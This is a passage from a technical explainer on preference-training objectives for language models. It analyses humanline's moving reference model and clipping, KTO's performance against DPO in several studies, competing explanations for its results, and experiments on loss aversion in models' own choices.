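5. Train at effective ratios of 1, 4/3 and 3/2, and compare the models on held-out prompts from the intended use. Add a ratio below 1 if a single bad output would do more harm than many good ones could make up for.
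6. During training, compare how far each class has moved from the reference point. If the rarer class has saturated and the model still handles those cases badly, collect more examples of it instead of raising its weight.

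## Distorted probabilities and a moving reference model

In 2025, Liu and colleagues added probability weighting, which KTO leaves out, in a method called humanline. They wanted to explain why training on fresh responses from the current policy (online data) usually works better than training on a fixed dataset (offline data). They argue that fresh responses come closer to what people think the model is likely to write.

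### How people weight chances

Prospect theory distorts cumulative probabilities. If a is the chance of an outcome at least as good as some gain, the capacity function turns it into a perceived chance:

Ω(a) = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, people perceive chances accurately. For most people γ is lower, and the median among Tversky and Kahneman's students was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance feels like 5.5%, a 50% chance like 42% and a 99% chance like 91%.

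The weight of a gain is the perceived chance of doing at least that well, minus the perceived chance of doing better. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a gamble has a 20% chance of winning $100, a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The chance of winning at least $50 is 80%. Suppose someone perceives this chance correctly but feels the 20% chance of $100 as 30%. The $100 then has a weight of 30%, and the $50 has a weight of 80% − 30% = 50%, less than its true chance of 60%. These figures are only illustrative, and with γ = 0.61 the weights would be 26% for the $100 and 35% for the $50.

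Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. The weights don't have to add up to 100%, and with the 1992 medians they add up to less than 90% in this example.

The distortion can greatly change a gamble's value. The gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100 was worth about $30 with the true probabilities, but is worth only about $2 with the median weights.

### From perception to clipping

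For text, the outcome is again the implied reward. Liu and colleagues assume, but do not test, that people distort the chances of a model's outputs the same way they distort the chances of winning money.

Their first premise is that training serves people best when it uses samples drawn as people perceive the model's output. A person's utility is the sum of each outcome's value times its perceived weight. If training samples come from another distribution Q, the average value will differ from this utility by at most

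‖v‖ · √(2 · KL(ω ‖ Q)),

where ω is the perceived distribution and ‖v‖ is the largest size the value can reach. If values never exceed 1 and the divergence is 0.02 nats, the error is at most 0.2.

This bound is useful only if the value function is bounded. KTO's is, but DPO's log σ and Tversky and Kahneman's power curve are not. The proof also treats ω as an ordinary probability distribution, so the weights would first need rescaling to add up to 1. Estimating utility accurately also doesn't guarantee that training will improve it.

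The second premise is that samples from the current policy are closer to the perceived distribution than old data is. If people perceive a distorted version of the policy's probabilities, its samples should roughly match that distribution. Good responses from a weaker model tend to have lower implied rewards, and those from a stronger model higher ones, so both give the wrong spread of outcomes. Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove this premise, but they support it with illustrative curves and measure no divergences. The premise is plausible when the old data is very different from the policy's output. But people overweight extreme outcomes, so a dataset with slightly more of them could be closer to the perceived distribution than fresh samples.

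The third premise connects perception to PPO's clipping through rejection sampling, a method that turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some. For long responses, Liu and colleagues simplify the perceived weight to p^γ, where p is the response's probability. Because p is a product over tokens, they can test one token at a time. A token fails if

π_θ / π_ref < M · B.

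Both probabilities are for the token given everything before it, and M is an upper bound on their ratio. B is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta(γ, 1) distribution. Its average is 0.5 when γ is 1 and 0.38 when γ is 0.61, so a lower γ lets through more of the unlikely tokens.

Humanline sampling adds a second test that uses the inverse ratio, and gives each Beta distribution a second adjustable parameter. A token that fails either test contributes nothing to the gradient, but it stays in the response because removing or replacing it could make the text incoherent.

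If both parameters of a Beta distribution grow in proportion, its random numbers cluster ever more tightly around their average. In the limit, M · B becomes a fixed threshold, ε_P. The second test gives an upper threshold, ε_R, and a token passes when

ε_P ≤ π_θ / π_ref ≤ ε_R.

Thresholds of 0.8 and 1.2 give PPO's usual clipping range. Liu and colleagues conclude that the clipped part of PPO and GRPO is a special case of humanline sampling, and that these methods already contain some human perceptual bias.

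The limit is mathematically sound but retains little of the psychology. In humans, γ lies between 0 and 1, whereas both Beta parameters go to infinity in this limit. The same construction could produce almost any pair of thresholds, whether or not they resembled human perception.

The earlier steps have problems too. Simplifying the weight to p^γ assumes that the total probability of more extreme outcomes is almost zero. This is false for a typical response, and typical outcomes are the ones people are supposed to underweight. The token test also doesn't produce the intended distribution. It accepts a token with probability proportional to (π_θ/π_ref)^γ, so accepted tokens drawn from the reference model have probabilities proportional to π_θ^γ · π_ref^(1−γ). When the two models are identical, this is the policy's own distribution, with no distortion at any γ.

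### Updating the reference model

Humanline makes two changes to an objective. The first, humanline syncing, copies the policy's weights into the reference model every k steps, after the trainer calculates the loss but before it updates the policy. With k = 1, the reference model is therefore always one update behind the policy.

The reasoning is that people judge a model by a standard that changes as the model does. With a moving reference model, KTO measures how much more likely a response has become since the last one or few updates, rather than since training began. The reference point z_0 changes in the same way, because its estimate uses the same two models.

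Suppose a desirable response's log-probability is now 30 nats higher than at the start of training, but the latest update lowered it by half a nat. With a fixed reference model and z_0 at 4 nats, the response counts as a gain of 26 nats. At β = 0.25, the value used in these experiments, its gradient weight is 0.6% of the peak. With k = 1, the reference is the model from just before the latest update, so if z_0 is near zero, the same response counts as a loss of half a nat and gets over 99% of the peak weight.

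Syncing the reference model at every step removes most of KTO's diminishing sensitivity. Unless one update changes a response's log-probability by several nats, every example stays near the steepest part of the S-shaped value function, where the curve is almost straight. Correct but difficult examples therefore keep their influence, and so do mislabelled ones, though Liu and colleagues report no tests with deliberately wrong labels. A linear value function did badly with a fixed reference model, so something else has to keep the policy from drifting too far.

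### Clipping each token

The second change, humanline clipping, limits each token's probability ratio before it enters the objective. The best range for instruction following was 0.22 to 4.48, or log-ratios of −1.5 to 1.5 nats. If a response has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.5, 2.5 and −0.2 nats, clipping reduces the second to 1.5 and the implied reward from 2.8 to 1.8. The clipped token still counts towards the reward but contributes no gradient. KTO also uses clipped ratios to estimate z_0.

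Unlike PPO's clipping, humanline clipping also removes the gradient for tokens whose probability has moved far in the wrong direction. If a token in a good response has fallen to a tenth of its recent probability, PPO can still raise that probability, while humanline clipping gives the token no gradient at that step.

Liu and colleagues allow the range to be asymmetric, but the best one they tested was symmetric in nats. It gave a DPO win rate of 24.8%, while four other ranges gave between 22.6% and 24.4%, with standard errors of about 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues chose the limits by experiment and did not derive them from any estimate of γ.

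### Closing the gap on instruction following

The main experiment trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. The offline data contained 10,000 pairs of responses scored by ArmoRM, a reward model. For the online data, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt, ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. KTO used the same pairs, split into single examples. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.

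The table gives win rates adjusted for response length, with unadjusted win rates in brackets.

| Objective | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online | Online with humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% (14.1%) | 22.2% (14.7%) | 22.5% (19.5%) | 22.8% (18.8%) |
| DPO | 18.1% (16.1%) | 24.8% (20.2%) | 25.0% (23.0%) | 26.8% (23.6%) |
| GRPO | 15.5% (12.6%) | 25.2% (18.1%) | 25.1% (18.8%) | 26.1% (21.6%) |

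On the adjusted measure, online training won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as offline training. Humanline closed almost all of this gap without fresh data, and its improvement over plain offline training was statistically significant for all three objectives.

The results are less consistent without the length adjustment. Humanline closed 89% of the gap for GRPO, 59% for DPO and only 11% for KTO. The KTO model's answers were about a fifth shorter than those of its online counterpart, which the length adjustment compensated for. When the offline responses came from Gemma2-9B-Instruct instead of Llama, humanline raised KTO's unadjusted win rate from 15.3% to 20.3%, so KTO with humanline doesn't always produce the weak result.

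Removing one change at a time showed that syncing provided most of the improvement. Without it, the model did about as badly as with plain offline training. Syncing alone still did worse than online training, and adding clipping eliminated the remaining difference. For GRPO, syncing every four steps worked as well as syncing every step, but longer intervals lowered the win rate.

The online runs also had a moving reference model. Liu and colleagues reset it at the start of each round of 1,024 prompts but never changed it in the plain offline runs, so the gap between the two doesn't measure the effect of fresh data alone. In another offline run, they copied the policy into the reference model immediately after an update, at intervals of 1,024, and this run did much worse than humanline. They give the interval in steps, but 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 make only about 313 steps, so they probably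 mean examples. If so, the schedule resembled the online one, and fresh data probably did matter.

The same run is their evidence that copying before the update works better than copying after it. But that run also copied far less often than humanline with k = 1, so the timing may not explain the difference.

Humanline was also faster than online training. GRPO with humanline took about twice as long as plain offline GRPO, because of the copying, while online GRPO took more than 12 times as long. The online time would be shorter if generation and training overlapped, as they often do in large systems.

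### Which old data works

Humanline did not rescue poor data. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma2-27B-Instruct with DPO on responses from two smaller models. These are the length-adjusted win rates:

| Source of responses | Plain offline | Offline with humanline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 48.6% | 56.3% |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 56.6% | 67.5% |

Online training reached 66.5%, so humanline matched it only with Gemma's responses. Switching from Llama's responses to Gemma's raised plain DPO's score by 8 points, about as much as adding humanline did with Llama's responses. Even with Gemma's responses, humanline's unadjusted win rate was lower than online training's, at 61.4% versus 74.2%.

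The average log-probability per token under the reference model before training was a useful predictor of data quality. Training on the quarter of responses with the lowest averages, from −1.03 to −0.36 nats per token, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. An average of −0.36 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 70%. Liu and colleagues think humanline clips unlikely responses more often and so learns less from them.

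This qualifies their suggestion that training data can come from anywhere. The offline data that worked best was made up of responses the model might well have generated itself.

### Mathematics with older samples

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, using rewards for correct, properly formatted answers to mathematics problems. Some runs sampled enough responses for 64 training steps at once, instead of sampling at every step. The total amount of data was the same, but by the end of each 64-step block the responses came from a policy 64 updates old.

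Plain GRPO did significantly worse with these older samples. With humanline, its rewards caught up with those of the fully online run within 1,000 steps. After 1,600 steps, both models scored 0.593 on MATH500, with a margin of error of 0.019, so they could still differ by a few points. The data was also newer than in the instruction-following experiment, since the policy generated a new batch every 64 steps.

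Syncing at every step, which had worked for instruction following, made the rewards collapse. Syncing every 12 to 24 steps avoided the collapse and still closed the gap. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the smaller model, but the two experiments also used different tasks and kinds of reward, so any of the three differences could be the cause.

They suggest that perceptual biases may help even in mathematics because people express reasoning in language. That explanation is weak for a task in which a program checks the answer.

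### Perception or stability

Both of humanline's changes resemble ordinary ways of keeping training stable. Schulman and colleagues introduced clipping for that reason, and researchers had tried moving reference models before humanline. The human explanation also fits the experiments awkwardly, because no person judged the training responses and nobody's expectations could have changed between training steps.

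Work on asynchronous training, in which generation and learning run at the same time, suggests a simpler explanation for the mathematics result. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) reports that when PPO compares the current policy with the older policy that generated the data, the age of the data alone pushes many token ratios outside the clipping range, which slows learning. Its remedy, decoupled PPO, separates the correction for old data from the limit on how far the policy moves. Humanline's syncing partly does the same, because it measures movement from a recent policy. It should therefore help with samples up to 64 updates old, regardless of how people perceive probability.

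A similar explanation applies to the findings on data quality. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that reduce the bias from training on another model's data by giving less weight to responses the current policy is unlikely to write. Humanline clipping works similarly but more crudely, dropping tokens whose probabilities have changed sharply.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) explains the success of fresh data differently. If batches are large enough, each update gives a policy whose samples better cover the responses training is meant to produce, which makes the next update more accurate. Humanline's results with fixed data suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, but they don't support the psychological one either.

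Some training methods that don't use prospect theory have similar designs. Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization, a variant of GRPO described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, clips each token's log-ratio before averaging so that a few extreme tokens don't destabilise the update.

Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human* reports Ethayarajh's observation that GLM-5, a Chinese model, used a combination of online and humanline alignment. *GLM-5* (2026) does describe similar methods. The developers regularly copied new weights to the model that generated responses, and ignored tokens whose probability ratio fell outside a fixed range. But they give stability as the reason, and compare ignoring tokens this way to an earlier technique called IcePop. They don't mention prospect theory or cite humanline, so GLM-5 supports the general design but isn't a replication of humanline.

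Liu and colleagues published their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. No other group seems to have published a replication or direct reply by December 2026.

The theory deserves some credit for leading them to a combination that worked with three quite different objectives. They also correctly expected humanline to add little to online training. But a stabiliser should also add little there, since fresh samples already come from a recent policy.

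Humanline sampling offers a more direct test, because it has parameters that could follow human perception. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it did no better than fixed clipping and was less stable. A stronger test would vary γ while keeping the number of rejected tokens constant. If values near 0.61 consistently beat 1, that would be hard to explain by stability alone. Researchers could also ask people how often they expect a model to give various answers, and compare their estimates with the model's actual frequencies.

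## Performance against preference-pair methods and the rival explanations

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected KTO to need more data than DPO, because splitting a preference pair into two labelled responses discards the information about which response beat which. They planned to make up for the weaker signal with more data, since single labels are easier to collect. In their 2024 experiments, however, KTO matched or beat DPO on the same data. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and later comparisons suggest that the result doesn't always hold.

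### The 2024 results

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on the same seven Pythia and Llama models, from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, that they had used to compare methods inside and outside the human-aware family. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every size. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

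The two larger Llama models did as well with KTO alone as with supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO, which was true of no other method in the experiment. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that response length was the reason. KTO left it roughly unchanged, whereas DPO without supervised fine-tuning made responses much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. GPT-4 judged the answers partly on conciseness, so this probably lowered DPO's scores considerably. In one published sample, a Llama 30B model trained with DPO even after supervised fine-tuning answered a request for shows like *Breaking Bad*, then made up four more exchanges with the user. Part of KTO's advantage may be that its models stopped at the end of the answer.

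Skipping supervised fine-tuning also made little difference with the newer Llama-3 8B. KTO alone scored 65.3 on BBH and 57.9 on GSM8K, compared with 65.2 and 60.2 when supervised fine-tuning came first.

KTO and DPO differed most when Zephyr-β-SFT, the model used in the ablation experiments, was trained on UltraFeedback. The last column shows results for KTO trained on only one response from each pair.

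| Test | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TyDi QA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, KTO answered 107 correctly and DPO answered 80, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But DPO had barely changed the model, so KTO was compared with a run that had learned very little. It isn't clear whether DPO would have done better with other settings.

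Extra training steps explain little of KTO's lead. Every method used batches of 32, and splitting the pairs gave KTO twice as many examples, so it took about twice as many steps in one pass through the data. But KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K in the runs with one response per prompt, where it had as many examples as DPO had pairs and so took about as many steps.

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated this test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, where keeping one response per prompt cut the training data by 72%. With GPT-4 as judge, the KTO model trained on this reduced data beat the dataset's target answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO and 65.2% for KTO on all the data. The 3.1-point difference between DPO and the reduced-data KTO model is only about one standard error, so it is safer to conclude that KTO did about as well as DPO with 28% of the data than that it did better.

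The difference between KTO and DPO was larger when humans judged the replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues sampled 256 conversations from the OpenAssistant test set and left out questions that needed special expertise, such as coding. Workers at an annotation company then chose between a model's reply and the target reply, in 214 comparisons for each model. They preferred the KTO model's reply 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time. This difference of 23 comparisons is significant at the 5% level, but the workers never compared the two models' replies directly.

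### Later comparisons

Jung and colleagues found that KTO raised the win rate over the starting model by only about half as much as DPO did on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. That data had been part of the training mixture for the Pythia and Llama models.

In comparisons from 2025 and 2026, KTO mostly performs as well as DPO or slightly worse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) tested eleven methods, including supervised fine-tuning, on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades out of 10. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports similar scores for smaller models, averaged over eight kinds of task, such as mathematics and role-play. The first four rows of the table come from the 2025 study and the last three from the 2026 study.

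| Model | Before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 8.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 7.5 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 2 Instruct 9B | 8.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.31 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.28 |

KTO averaged 8.78 over the four larger models, tenth of the eleven methods, while DPO averaged 9.05. Nearly all of that gap comes from Mistral, and the two methods are practically tied on the other three models. On the three smaller models, preference training changed scores so little that they hardly distinguish one objective from another. KTO slightly lowered the scores of all three.

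Equal averages can also conceal different strengths. On SmolLM, KTO scored 1.65 points higher than DPO on writing and 0.95 lower on reasoning.

In the most carefully controlled comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes with the same code, data and optimiser. The models generated their own preference pairs from GSM8K's training problems, and Li tested the models on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions.

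| Parameters | Before | DPO | KTO | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 33.8% | IPO, 34.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 49.1% | 51.2% | SGRPO (a form of GRPO), 58.0% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 14.4% | 15.3% | Supervised fine-tuning, 18.4% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 83.9% | 80.2% | SimPO, 85.8% |

KTO's leads at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters are about as large as the variation between training runs. The scores at 3 billion are low mainly because of formatting. The untrained model scored 62.9% under a lenient reading of its answers and 10.7% under the strict one. At 7 billion, DPO leads by 3.6 points, or 48 questions, which is more than would be expected from the choice of questions alone. But KTO's score comes from a single run, and a software bug made DPO's repeated runs identical, so the variation between runs at this size is unknown.

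Li also trained DPO and 19 alternatives, including KTO, five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of tests. This is limited evidence that the methods perform equally, because even a method that scored 4.1 points higher than DPO did not pass the corrected threshold. The differences nearly vanished on MATH, a harder set of problems outside the training task, where the best and worst of five methods were 0.54 points apart.

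KTO also trailed DPO in all four settings of the humanline study, which two of KTO's creators co-wrote.

In the personalisation experiments of Ma and colleagues, KTO did worse than both BCO and CoPE, a method based on DPO, on all five writing tasks. For scholarly titles, KTO lowered the starting model's word-overlap score from 0.514 to 0.491, while BCO scored 0.507 and CoPE 0.519. However, the "undesirable" examples for KTO and BCO were other users' texts, which were often good titles, while CoPE built a separate negative example for each of the user's own texts. The result is therefore better evidence about the choice of negative examples than about the objective.

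Researchers were still using KTO in late 2026. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) trains models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO. For KTO, it splits each preference pair into two examples and uses the default weights. KTO is least useful in this situation, because DPO can use the existing pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues call KTO the natural choice for single labels, especially unbalanced ones, but consider the choice less clear for paired data. Comparing KTO with BCO is more useful for single labels, which DPO can't use.

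### Whether tuning explains the difference

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO needs a higher learning rate than DPO. If they are right, the many comparisons that train both at the same rate put one method at a disadvantage. Li used 10⁻⁶ for every method in the main experiments, as did Jung and colleagues. That is twice DPO's usual default and a fifth of the starting rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, though it is within Hugging Face's more cautious limit.

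*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trains both DPO and KTO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the recommended starting rate for KTO. It sets β to 0.2 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO, and the higher value makes KTO's examples saturate sooner.

The size of the hyperparameter search also differs between methods. *ξ-DPO* (2026) lists three values of β each for DPO and KTO, with KTO's class weights fixed at 1. For SimPO it lists four values of one parameter and six of another, or 24 combinations. The DPO and KTO searches were therefore the same size, but a win for SimPO over either might partly reflect its larger search.

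A low learning rate could explain some of KTO's poor results, but probably not all. KTO's best results against DPO, in 2024, also came at DPO's default learning rate. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately, APO-Zero, which is closely related to KTO, still scored below DPO on ArenaHard. Tuning standard KTO and DPO in the same way, on more than one dataset, would resolve much of the uncertainty about the learning rate's effect.

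One reason the two methods often come out close is that they start in the same direction. Before training, every implied reward is zero, so DPO's gradient for a pair is

−(β/2) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

If KTO gets the same two responses as separate examples with equal weights, their gradients add up to the same expression with β/4 in place of β/2. AdamW largely removes this difference in gradient size. The methods diverge only once the implied rewards have spread out enough for the shape of the curve to matter, so short or gentle training should give similar models.

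### Do the objectives work because they share human biases?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that objectives such as DPO and KTO succeed partly because they reflect biases in human decision-making. They cite the better results of human-aware objectives and ablations in which most changes to KTO's design made it worse. The ablations show that the design affects performance, but they don't show that it works because it reflects human biases.

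KTO's largest improvement over DPO was in mathematics, where a program checks the final answer and a reader's sense of gain or loss doesn't affect the score. The feedback in UltraFeedback was also synthetic rather than human. If KTO's advantage came from modeling how people perceive gains and losses, the largest improvements would more naturally appear where people judge the output.

Matching human loss aversion more closely also didn't improve KTO. In the sweep over class weights, the setting closest to the human average had by far the worst BBH score. If KTO worked because it resembles human decision-making, one would expect closer matches to do better.

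*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) raises a different objection. KTO blocks the gradient through its reference point, so its updates don't follow the gradient of the objective as written, which could in principle keep training from converging. This also weakens the claim that KTO directly maximises human utility, because an update that raises the value of a desirable response at a fixed reference point can also raise the reference point, which cancels some of the gain.

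Prospect theory's value curve came from choices about money. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave open which value functions and reference points describe how people perceive language, and how these vary between people and topics.

Measuring such a curve would be harder than it was for money. Money already has a scale, so Tversky and Kahneman could offer a student $100 knowing that it was twice $50. An experimenter could offer someone a choice between a mediocre answer for certain and an even chance of an excellent or a useless one, but would first need a scale on which to place the three answers. The price people would pay for each answer might serve as that scale. Even then, the curve would be over quality, and someone would still have to relate quality to nats.

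### Is KTO a binary classifier in disguise?

Jung and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no psychology, based on the link they proved between BCO and DPO. With a and b again standing for β times the implied rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses, and the reference point at zero, their theorem is

−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b).

The left side is DPO's training loss, and the right side is the cross-entropy. Each term on the right involves only one response, so engineers can minimise the cross-entropy without preference pairs, which lowers an upper bound on DPO's training loss.

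This theorem applies to cross-entropy, not to KTO's own curve. With z_0 at zero and equal weights, KTO's training loss for the two responses is 1 − σ(a) + σ(b), which never exceeds 2, while DPO's has no upper limit. If a is −2.5 and b is 2.5, DPO's training loss is 5.01 and KTO's is 1.85. KTO's objective therefore can't be an upper bound on DPO's.

KTO is still a classifier in a straightforward sense. If σ(u) is the probability that a response is good, then 1 − σ(u) is the probability given to the wrong label when the response is good. KTO minimises the average probability of the wrong label, while cross-entropy minimises the average negative log probability of the right one. Both separate good responses from bad ones, but a badly misclassified example has far more influence under cross-entropy.

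Even for cross-entropy, the upper bound can be too high to guarantee much. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one response and 40% the other, and the trainer splits each preference into two labels. Cross-entropy is then lowest when a is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and b is −0.405, which gives a margin of 0.81. DPO's training loss is lowest at a margin of 0.405, and at 0.81 it is 0.692, almost the same as the 0.693 before training. If the raters are unanimous, both losses keep falling as the margin grows.

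The experiments partly support the classifier explanation. In the ablations, replacing KTO's curve with the one from cross-entropy brought its scores close to DPO's, as we would expect from the theorem. But the theorem can't account for the 13.5 points by which standard KTO beat DPO on GSM8K, since KTO lost most of that lead without its S-shaped curve.

On Anthropic's data, Jung and colleagues found that plain cross-entropy performed worse than DPO, much as KTO did. When they moved the reference point to the midpoint between good and bad responses, cross-entropy matched DPO overall and slightly outperformed it in two of the four combinations of model and dataset.

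### Does a bounded objective help with noisy labels?

KTO's bounded, symmetric training loss makes it somewhat resistant to random label errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO matched or beat DPO on public feedback datasets because those datasets are full of errors and contradictions.

Researchers can test this explanation by adding errors on purpose. When Nishimori and colleagues flipped the labels on 40% of pairs, the S-shaped objective's lead over DPO was larger on both datasets than it was with no labels flipped. The lead with no labels flipped could come from errors already in the data or from something else.

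The same experiments make KTO's poor results on Anthropic's data harder to explain. That data records the judgments of many people, so a noise-resistant method should have done well there, and the S-shaped objective did slightly better than DPO when it had pairs. KTO, which uses the same curve on single responses, gained half as much as DPO. The models and settings differed, but this suggests that the curve didn't cause KTO's poor results. Splitting the pairs or estimating a shared reference point seems a more likely cause, especially since moving the reference point helped cross-entropy so much.

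### Preference and utility

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that predicting which response people prefer is different from giving them something they value. For a logistic value function, they prove that adding an amount h(x), which depends only on the prompt, to any scores R(x, y) can change the values people place on the responses without changing the Bradley-Terry probabilities or the best policy under RLHF.

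Suppose two responses to a prompt have scores of 3 and 1. The chance that a person prefers the better one is σ(2), or 88%. With a reference point of 2, their values are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27, so one response is a gain and the other a relative loss. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the preference at 88%. But if the reference point is still 2, both values are almost 1, and the person is very happy with either response. Even unlimited comparisons between the two responses could not distinguish these cases.

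The proof depends on keeping the reference point fixed while the scores change. Under the general definition of a human-aware loss, the reference point is an average reward over responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score would then also raise the reference point by 10, to 12, and the values would return to 0.73 and 0.27. So the theorem holds for a person whose standard comes from outside the prompt, such as someone used to a better assistant, but fails for someone who judges each response only against the alternatives.

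The theorem also doesn't prove that KTO produces more utility than DPO, or any at all. It concerns the scores in a person's mind, which neither method observes. Single labels could in principle carry some information about how high those scores are, since a person can give a thumbs-up to both responses. But most of the experiments made KTO's labels by splitting pairs, and the loser of a pair was always labeled "undesirable", even if it was excellent. Those labels contain no information about value that the preferences lacked, so such information can't explain why KTO did better than DPO on the same pairs.

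Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the theorem helps explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges (10.8 points) than with GPT-4 (5.2 points). The 5.6-point difference is only about one standard error if the two sets of judgments were independent, and a difference of this size would need about four times as many judgments to reach significance at the 5% level. The human judges were also choosing between two replies, so the evaluation measured their preferences. Testing utility would require asking people to rate each reply separately, or recording whether it solved their problem.

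### Observations that separate the explanations

The most informative experiment so far is the ablation that changed only the shape of KTO's value function. Both versions are classifiers, but the S-shaped one did much better on GSM8K, so being a classifier doesn't fully explain KTO's performance. The result fits the noise explanation and the one based on human decision-making equally well, because the S-shaped curve is both bounded and closer to Tversky and Kahneman's.

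Adding loss aversion could distinguish the human explanation from the noise explanation. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, a gain of size z is worth z^0.88 and a loss of the same size is worth −λz^0.88. If λ is 1, the two values cancel, and the training losses for the two labels add up to a constant, as they do in KTO. If λ is 2.25, the loss outweighs the gain by 1.25 · z^0.88, which grows with distance from the reference point. Random label errors would then penalise a confident policy, as they do in DPO. Human loss aversion therefore removes the property that makes KTO resistant to noise. Adding it should help if the human explanation is right and hurt if the noise explanation is right, with the most harm when many labels are wrong.

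The closest existing evidence is the sweep over class weights, where equal weights did best on three of the four tests. This favours the noise explanation only weakly, because class weights depend on the label rather than the side of the reference point, and the experiment included no added label errors.

With a KL-based reference point, the S-shaped curve beat cross-entropy in the Zephyr ablations. But cross-entropy with a reference point midway between the classes beat KTO in Jung and colleagues' experiments on Anthropic's data and Ma and colleagues' experiments on personal writing. These comparisons with KTO changed both the curve and the reference point. Testing both curves with both reference points, on clean and deliberately corrupted labels, would show which change mattered. This would need only eight combinations, though each should have its own search over learning rates.

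On present evidence, the most plausible reason for KTO's successes is that its bounded curve limits the influence of bad examples. Its imperfect reference point plausibly explains some of its failures. Neither explanation requires the objective to match how people judge gains and losses.

### Loss aversion in models' own choices

KTO's value function describes how a person judges a response. Researchers have studied the separate question of how language models themselves choose between gambles, but without comparing training objectives.

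Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chat models to choose between sure amounts of money and 50–50 gambles with stakes of £0.20 to £12. The estimated loss-aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, around the neutral value of 1. Most models largely followed expected value.

When asked to rate how a single outcome would feel, from −50 to +50, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at only about −25. The ratings also flattened far more sharply than Tversky and Kahneman's curve as outcomes grew. When two of the models rated many outcomes together in one prompt, the ratings became almost a straight line. A model without chat training also rated gains more intensely when it rated outcomes one at a time, so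 preference fine-tuning is unlikely to be the only cause.

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether wording changes how much risk models take, using five models and scenarios from sport, business and international conflict. In a championship game, the models chose the riskiest tactic 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the score was level. That looks like prospect theory, but it is also sensible strategy, since a small, certain gain wins a tied game but doesn't help a team that is 15 points down. In a scenario about changing careers, the effect reversed, and the models chose the safe option more often when the wording stressed losses. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same choices as pure mathematics.
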